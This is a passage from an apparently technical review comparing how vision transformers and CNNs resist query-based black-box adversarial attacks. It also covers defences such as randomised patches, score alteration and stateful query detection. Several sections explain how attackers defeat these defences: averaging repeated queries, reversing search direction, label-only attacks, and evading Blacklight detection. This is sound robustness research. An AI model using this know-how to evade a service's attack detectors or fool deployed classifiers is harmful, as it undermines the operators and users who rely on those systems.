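Here $z$ is the distance from the new centre to the boundary, divided by the typical distance that a random sample moves along the normal, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The expression is proportional to the amount that each unit of cost adds to the squared cosine between the estimated and true normals. At $c=100$ it is largest when about 97.5% of the answers are wrong labels. Each query then adds about a fifth as much to the squared cosine as it would without the shift, but at about a fifteenth of the cost, so the total cost of an estimate of a given quality falls by a factor of about 3.2. In practice the attacker also has to guess the angle between the normal and the line to the original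 picture, because this angle determines how far to move the centre.

Salmani and colleagues tested both changes on 500 ImageNet pictures. These are the median $L_2$ sizes on ViT-B/32 at $c=100$, before and after adapting each attack:

| Attack on ViT-B/32 | Total cost 15,000 | Total cost 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 18.2 → 9.7 | 5.1 → 3.7 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 63.1 → 25.3 | 4.2 → 2.1 |
| GeoDA | 18.7 → 15.6 | 4.0 → 2.0 |
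| CGBA | 17.0 → 13.4 | 2.1 → 1.4 |

SurFree doesn't estimate normals, so it gains only from the adapted search. After adaptation, it was the best of the four at the smaller budget, which allows at most 150 queries that return the original label. CGBA was best at the larger budget. A ranking based on the number of queries may therefore not apply to a service that penalises some of them. RayS would probably do badly on such a service, because every sign flip it rejects has returned the original label.

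The changed sampling cannot explain all of the reported gains. At $c=2$, the expression above predicts a saving of only about 5%, yet at a total cost of 10,000, HopSkipJumpAttack's median on ViT-B/32 fell from 18.3 to 2.7 with the new sampling. The two versions must also have differed in something else, possibly the search space.

### Early comparisons of transformers and CNNs

Several groups compared transformers with CNNs in 2021, and most concluded that transformers were more robust. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao and colleagues compared them under white-box and black-box attacks and tested whether adversarial examples made for one kind of model fool the other. They also compared certified robustness, a guarantee that no perturbation below a given size changes the label. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, whose tests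 included RayS and Square Attack, found both plain ViTs and ViT-CNN hybrids more robust than CNNs.

When attackers had full gradients, the robustness ranking depended on the attack. According to *MIMIR* (2023), Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that, among models of equal size, ResNets were more robust to a one-step attack and transformers were more robust to a multi-step one. Mahmood and colleagues found that the strongest multi-step attack broke every model completely at the perturbation limits they used, so its results didn't distinguish between the models.

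Mahmood and colleagues also ran RayS with 10,000 queries on 1,000 images per model. On CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.031, three ViTs still classified between 8.2% and 14.5% of images correctly, while two ResNets classified at most 0.8% correctly. On ImageNet, with a limit of 0.062, the order reversed: ViT-B/16 classified 1.6% correctly and ResNet-50 3.1%. But after 10,000 queries RayS had succeeded on nearly every ImageNet image, so this ranking depends on a difference of about 15 images. Success rates at smaller query budgets would have been more informative.

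Benz and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack and Bandits on 100 pictures. For Bandits they allowed 10,000 queries and an $L_2$ size of 5. Their published averages cover successes only, and the last column of this table adds each failure as 10,000 queries:

| Model | Boundary Attack, $L_2$ size | Bandits, success rate | Average queries, successes only | Average with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
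| ViT-B/16 | 3.98 | 91% | 1,307 | 2,089 |
| ViT-L/16 | 7.41 | 81% | 2,558 | 3,972 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 1.97 | 41% | 1,748 | 6,617 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.47 | 98% | 861 | 1,044 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.74 | 94% | 743 | 1,298 |
| ResNet-50 with extra pre-training | 1.85 | 85% | 893 | 2,259 |

The two ViTs needed the largest perturbations under the Boundary Attack. Under Bandits, ViT-B/16 was harder to attack than the ResNet-50 pretrained on a large collection of photos with hashtags when the average included only successful attacks, but slightly easier when failures were counted. With only 100 images, the difference in success rates between these two models could be due to chance. MLP-Mixer-B/16, which has no attention, was by far the hardest model to attack with Bandits, but not the hardest with the Boundary Attack.

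### Hard to search or hard to fool?

When a query attack ends with a large perturbation, the boundary may be far away or the search may be slow. Benz and colleagues also ran Carlini and Wagner's full-gradient attack, which gives a much tighter upper bound on the smallest perturbation. The perturbations it found had an $L_2$ size of 0.459 for ViT-L/16 and 0.371 for ResNet-50, a difference of 24%. Under the Boundary Attack, ViT-L/16's perturbation was more than four times as large as ResNet-50's. The Boundary Attack therefore overestimated the smallest perturbation by a factor of at least 16 for ViT-L/16 and at least 4.7 for ResNet-50, though the Boundary Attack ran on fewer pictures. Most of ViT-L/16's apparent advantage seems to come from the difficulty of the search.

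Tolerance of random noise could explain part of this difficulty. For one picture from each dataset, Mahmood and colleagues mapped how the label changes along the gradient and along a random direction perpendicular to it. On the CIFAR-10 picture, random noise didn't change any ViT's label within the range they mapped, while a small amount changed the ResNets' labels. Attacks that start from random noise therefore tend to start farther from the original image on a ViT, as PAR did in Shi and colleagues' tests. After a fixed number of queries, the perturbation can still be larger on the ViT, even if its nearest decision boundary is no farther away.

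Another explanation, from Zhou and colleagues, is that transformers looked robust because researchers tested them with attacks that were designed for CNNs and don't exploit a ViT's sensitivity to changes in individual patches. In their tests, ResNet-50 was far easier to attack than DeiT-S with Sign-OPT, but harder with their own method, AdvViT+.

But AdvViT+ works less well on CNNs than the method it builds on, so it can also make CNNs look more robust than they are. A fairer comparison uses the most successful attack for each model. By that standard, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S are almost equal, at 70% and 72%, which supports the view that a poorly suited attack had exaggerated the transformer's robustness. The larger transformers, DeiT-B, Swin-S and Swin-B, are still harder to attack than either CNN. The gap under Sign-OPT need not come from patches, because SurFree closed most of it and doesn't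 use any information about a ViT's patches.

One experiment does suggest that patches shape the perturbations themselves. Benz and colleagues trained three small networks, including a ViT and a CNN, to tell apart just two pictures, one with a vertical stripe and one with a horizontal stripe. Gradient attacks produced perturbations made of square patches on the ViT and repeated stripes on the CNN. The ViT's perturbation was more than twice as large as the CNN's, but results from such a simple task are weak evidence about networks trained on photos.

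### Training data, model size, patch size and recipe

The models in these comparisons differ in many ways besides whether they use attention. Benz and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out other causes is nearly impossible with publicly available models.

Training data affects how transformers compare with convolutional networks. Bhojanapalli and colleagues, in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), measured accuracy on images with natural damage such as noise and blur. When trained on a small dataset, ViTs were less robust than ResNets of similar size, and larger ViTs were no better. Most ViTs became more robust when trained on ImageNet-21k, and with an even larger dataset they did better than ResNets against most kinds of damage. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* also found that ViT-B/16 did worse on natural robustness tests after pre-training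 on the standard ImageNet than on ImageNet-21k.

Adversarial perturbations show a similar effect. When ViT-L/16 had trained only on the standard ImageNet, the perturbation size that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed fell from 0.459 to 0.335, below ResNet-50's 0.371. Extra data helped ResNet-50 less, as the hashtagged photos raised its value only to 0.380. Two of the CNNs that Mahmood and colleagues tested had pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, as the ViTs had. Under RayS on CIFAR-10, these CNNs still classified only 0.9% and 3.7% of pictures correctly, fewer than any of the ViTs, so pre-training alone doesn't explain the ViTs' lead there.

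The content of the training data also affects robustness. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that both ViTs and CNNs became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks when trained on stylised images, which teach a model to rely on shapes more than textures.

Larger transformers usually resisted query attacks better. Under RayS, ViT-B/16 still classified 8.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and ViT-L/16 classified 14.5% correctly. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the highest attack success rates fell as model size increased from DeiT-T to DeiT-B. ViT-B has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, so comparing those two can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size. Greater size may protect only against weaker attacks. In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, adding attention blocks made models more robust to adversarial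 examples transferred from other models, but not to white-box attacks.

Larger patches also seem to make query attacks somewhat harder. In Salmani and colleagues' tests at $c=2$ and a total cost of 15,000, the original CGBA reached a median $L_2$ perturbation size of 1.4 on ViT-B/32 and 1.0 on ViT-B/16. The median starting distances also differed, at about 70 and 57. RayS was also less successful against ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-10, where it left 11.1% of pictures correctly classified, compared with 8.2% for ViT-B/16. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found the reverse for natural damage, against which smaller patches made ViTs more robust when there was enough training data.

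The training recipe may matter as much as any of these. *MIMIR* cites later work in which CNNs were as robust to adversarial attacks as ViTs when trained with suitable settings. Mahmood and colleagues used the same kind of adversarial training on three ViTs and a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-10. At the strongest setting, the ResNet kept 44.5% accuracy under their strongest gradient attack, while the ViTs kept between 29.4% and 33.7%. All four had 0% accuracy without this training.

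Recent query results also show no clean divide between transformers and CNNs. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 tests of DPAttack, ConvNeXt-Base was as hard to attack within 50 queries as DeiT-B and SwinV2-T, and much harder than ResNet-50. ConvNeXt is a CNN whose layout and training both borrow from transformers. It has no attention, so attention can't explain its resistance, but this test doesn't separate the effects of its layout and training. Gu, Tresp and Qin's ResNet-50 and DeiT-small, which are similar in size and share a training recipe, would be a better pair for comparing architectures, but their attacks on that pair used gradients.

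## Defences that make answers less informative

In nearly all the tests so far, the model returned exact scores and always gave the same answer for the same picture. Gradient estimation and random search both rely on this, because they compare the scores of two almost identical pictures. A defender can make this comparison unreliable by adding randomness to the model or altering the scores it returns. Neither defence requires retraining, and accuracy on ordinary pictures need not fall much.

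### Randomising a ViT's patches

Gu and colleagues designed three defences that use the structure of a ViT. Each makes a new random choice for every query:

- The first shuffles the position vectors of a few patches before the first layer. Attention ignores order, so this has the same effect as moving those patches around in the picture.
- The second drops a few patches. Attention accepts a sequence of any length, so the rest of the network runs as usual and slightly faster.
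- The third leaves out some entries of the vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$, and computes attention from the entries that remain.

For the first two, they tried shares between 1% and 10%, or about 2 to 20 of 196 patches. They then ran Square Attack with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.03 on a ViT-S and a ResNet-50. The table also includes two older defences that work on any image model:

| Defence | ViT-S, accuracy without attack | ViT-S, attacks that failed | ResNet-50, accuracy without attack | ResNet-50, attacks that failed |
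|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 1.2% | 75.9% | 0.7% |
| Random noise on the input | 81.4% | 72.0% | 75.8% | 36.2% |
| Random resizing and padding | 81.0% | 89.5% | 75.2% | 78.5% |
| Shuffled positions | 81.4% | 92.6% | – | – |
| Dropped patches | 81.4% | 90.6% | – | – |
| Sampled attention entries | 81.0% | 95.4% | – | – |

The three new defences lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points, but they beat random resizing by only 1 to 6 points. Most of the protection therefore comes from randomness in general, not from applying it to patches. On ViT-Tiny, the new defences stopped only 64–72% of attacks. Combining all three was about as effective as the average of the three used separately. Fine-tuning ViT-S with the randomness switched on was more effective, raising the share of failed attacks to 98.4% with accuracy still at 81.4%.

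Gu and colleagues also plotted accuracy against attack failures for two label-only attacks, HopSkipJumpAttack and GeoDA. At the same accuracy, the new defences again stopped more attacks than the older ones. Random labels near the decision boundary can cause errors in the bisections these attacks use.

In these tests Square Attack made only 100 steps, so the failure rates don't show how the defences hold up against a longer attack. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, allowed 10,000 queries. Their defence adds Gaussian noise to the numbers inside the network, at a strength that costs about one point of accuracy. These are their ImageNet results, without and with the defence:

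| Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after Square Attack | Accuracy after NES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 79.2% → 78.2% | 0.0% → 60.2% | 7.3% → 47.5% |
| DeiT | 82.0% → 80.8% | 0.0% → 69.1% | 0.8% → 59.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4% → 79.7% | 0.2% → 36.0% | 4.3% → 16.8% |
| VGG19 | 74.2% → 72.7% | 0.0% → 21.6% | 0.0% → 18.5% |

The defence helped the transformers far more than the CNNs, possibly because transformers tolerate more noise before losing accuracy, so the defender can add more. The defence does not have to involve patches. Plain noise on the input protected the ViT almost as well, leaving it with 58.1% accuracy after Square Attack.

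### Does averaging rescue the attacker?

An attacker can send the same picture $k$ times and average the scores. As $k$ grows, the average approaches a fixed function of the picture, which describes the randomised model in use. Gu and colleagues give two reasons why averaging shouldn't work, the first being that the estimated gradients remain wrong because the network is highly non-linear. The gradient of the averaged scores may differ from the original model's, but the attacker needs to fool only the randomised model.

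Their second reason, the number of queries, is sounder. Suppose a random step typically changes the true score by $s$, and each answer has a random error of typical size $\sigma$. If both are Gaussian, the probability that the attacker mistakes a good step for a bad one, or the reverse, is

$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{s\sqrt k}\right)$$

Nguyen and colleagues derive a similar expression for $k=1$. If the error is five times as large as the typical change, the attacker is wrong 46% of the time with single answers, little better than guessing. Averaging 25 answers reduces this to 30%, and averaging 100 to 20%. Averaging $k$ answers reduces the random error only by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, but requires $k$ times as many queries per step.

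This doesn't mean that a complete attack costs $k$ times as much, because an attack that doesn't average can stall. Random search usually remembers the lowest score so far. If that score was low by luck, the search then rejects real improvements. Nguyen and colleagues' results on a VGG19 for CIFAR-10, defended by internal noise, show how much averaging can help within the same budget of 10,000 queries. SignHunter is a score-based attack that flips the signs of the perturbation:

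| Attack | Accuracy left, single answers | Accuracy left, averages of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 58.4% | 23.1% |
| SignHunter | 42.4% | 17.0% |
| NES | 77.9% | 86.0% |

Averaging over repeated queries made the first two attacks much stronger, although they could take only a tenth as many steps. It made NES weaker, because NES already adds up many random directions. The errors therefore partly cancel without repeated queries, and repeating a query leaves fewer queries for new directions.

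Averaging can therefore make some attacks work again. Gu and colleagues report no such test of their own defences, so it is unclear how well these would hold up on a ViT. This kind of randomness makes an attack need more queries but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Nguyen and colleagues' analysis assumes that the defended model's average answer equals the original model's. If so, every picture that fools the original also fools the defended model on average.

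Randomness can still be useful alongside adversarial training, which makes the model itself more robust. On a small ResNet for CIFAR-10, accuracy after 1,000 queries of Square Attack was 32.5% with adversarial training alone, 37.6% with internal noise alone and 77.8% with both.

### Changing the scores but keeping the label

A defender can also leave the model alone and alter only the scores it returns. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, make the scores rise when they should fall. Let $l$ be the top class's lead over the runner-up, measured in logits, the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. The defence divides possible leads into intervals of width $\tau$ and reverses the trend within each:

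$$l_{\text{mid}}=\tau\left(\left\lfloor\frac{l}{\tau}\right\rfloor+\frac12\right),\qquad l_{\text{shown}}=l_{\text{mid}}-\alpha\,(l-l_{\text{mid}})$$

With the paper's settings of $\tau=6$ and $\alpha=1$, the defence displays a true lead of 5 as 1 and a true lead of 1 as 5. An attacker who tries to reduce the displayed lead pushes the true lead up towards 6 and gets stuck there, because the displayed lead jumps to 12 once the true lead passes 6. The defence also adjusts the top probability to match the model's accuracy more closely.

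With a perturbation limit of 4/255 and 2,500 queries, Square Attack reduced the accuracy of a WideResNet-50, a CNN, from 77.1% to 9.3% without the defence, but accuracy under attack was 62.5% with it. An attacker who suspects such a reversal can search in the opposite direction, so Chen and colleagues also designed a smoother version based on a sine curve. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that this version is vulnerable too. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, Square Attack's success rate rose from 45.8% to 81.4% when the attack switched its search direction after every ten consecutive failures.

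The defence proposed in *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the logits by one random positive number $m$, drawn anew for each query. The ratio between any two probabilities then becomes

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'}=\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{m}$$

If "tabby" has a probability of 0.62 and "tiger cat" 0.21, their ratio is about 3. The ratio becomes 1.7 with $m=0.5$ and 26 with $m=3$, but "tabby" always remains the more probable label. On ResNet-50, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 60% when $m$ ranged from 0.5 to 10, and to 49% when it ranged up to 1,000.

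With the wider range, the successful attacks took an average of 14 queries, so the stripes or the first large squares were enough to make the model mislabel about half the pictures, with almost no guidance from the scores. Altering the scores can't prevent these early successes, because the attacker can recognise them from the wrong label alone.

On ResNet-18, again with 10,000 queries and the narrower range, the success rate was 60% without averaging, 55% with averages of ten and 74% with averages of 100. These tests may still overstate the protection. Multiplying every logit by the same number does not change the ratios between the gaps separating the logits, so a single answer reveals those ratios exactly, and the tested attacks did not use them.

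### Gradient confusion, and tests on a ViT

Javeri and colleagues proposed a defence that uses no randomness. For each query, it calculates how the logits respond to changes in the picture. It then searches for altered probabilities that would make an attacker infer a gradient pointing away from the true one, without changing the top label. Averaging can't remove this error because it is the same every time.

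If the inferred gradient is at an angle $\theta$ to the true one, an attacker misjudges a small random step with probability $\theta/\pi$. During attacks on ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the average angle was about 25–28°, which implies mistakes on only 14–16% of steps. That seems too few to explain why Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.4% to 30.7%. Abrupt jumps in the altered scores between similar pictures may also contribute. Javeri and colleagues' theorem does not support their claim that the defence provably slows gradient estimation. It only loosens an upper bound on how far the attack may still be from convergence, and an attack can be just as fast under a looser bound.

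They also tested ViT-B/16 with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and 1,000 queries. Ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 97.9% of pictures without a defence, 33.8% with gradient confusion and 26.7% with the sine version of Chen and colleagues' defence. The next table gives success rates for two attacks adapted to the defences:

| Defence of ViT-B/16 | Averages of ten answers | Switching direction after failures |
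|---|---|---|
| Sine post-processing | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Random logit scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% |

Javeri and colleagues rank gradient confusion first because the averaging attack reached only 30.1% against it, the lowest result for the three defences. But the ordinary attack reached 33.8%, and an attacker can use that instead. With that figure, gradient confusion's lead over random logit scaling shrinks from about 6 points to 2.4. Averaging weakened the attack on both defences without randomness because nine out of ten queries only repeated an earlier answer.

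Gradient confusion adds about 15% to the model's running time. It also distorts the scores most, which is a drawback for users who rely on the model's confidence. On ImageNet, the absolute changes in the class probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random logit scaling and 0.28 for post-processing.

### Why label-only attacks still work

All three defences keep the top label of every picture, so an attack that reads only this label gets the same answers as before and needs just as many queries. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this with SignFlip, a label-only attack, on a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10. The model's accuracy under attack was 20.5% without a defence and 20.4% with post-processing. Noise on the input raised it to 85.5% and internal noise to 82.5%, because noise can change labels as well as scores. But these stronger noise levels reduced accuracy on ordinary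 pictures by about 4 and 6 points, respectively.

Chen and colleagues accept that their defence doesn't stop label-only attacks, but consider such attacks too slow to be a practical threat. Newer label-only attacks have weakened that argument. ADBA and DPAttack often succeed on a ViT within a few hundred queries, and none of the three defences would slow them down. An attacker who is given misleading scores can ignore them and use one of these attacks instead.

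Altered scores can also mislead an evaluator. Chen and colleagues warn that their defence would raise a model's result on AutoAttack, a standard set of robustness tests, even though it doesn't improve worst-case robustness.

### Detecting series of similar queries

A service can also look for signs of an attack in the queries themselves, without changing its answers. Query attacks send many slightly different versions of one picture, which ordinary users rarely do. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes several detection methods. One compresses each picture into a short description and compares it with earlier queries from the same account. Another, Blacklight, computes a set of fingerprints from overlapping sections of each picture and compares them with a database of past queries. A third flags accounts that send many pictures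 whose top two classes have nearly equal probabilities, a sign that someone is probing the decision boundary.

This kind of detection doesn't depend on whether an attack uses scores or labels, but it can raise false alarms when legitimate queries are nearly identical, such as successive stills from a security camera. Liu and colleagues report that a modified version of DPAttack can evade Blacklight.
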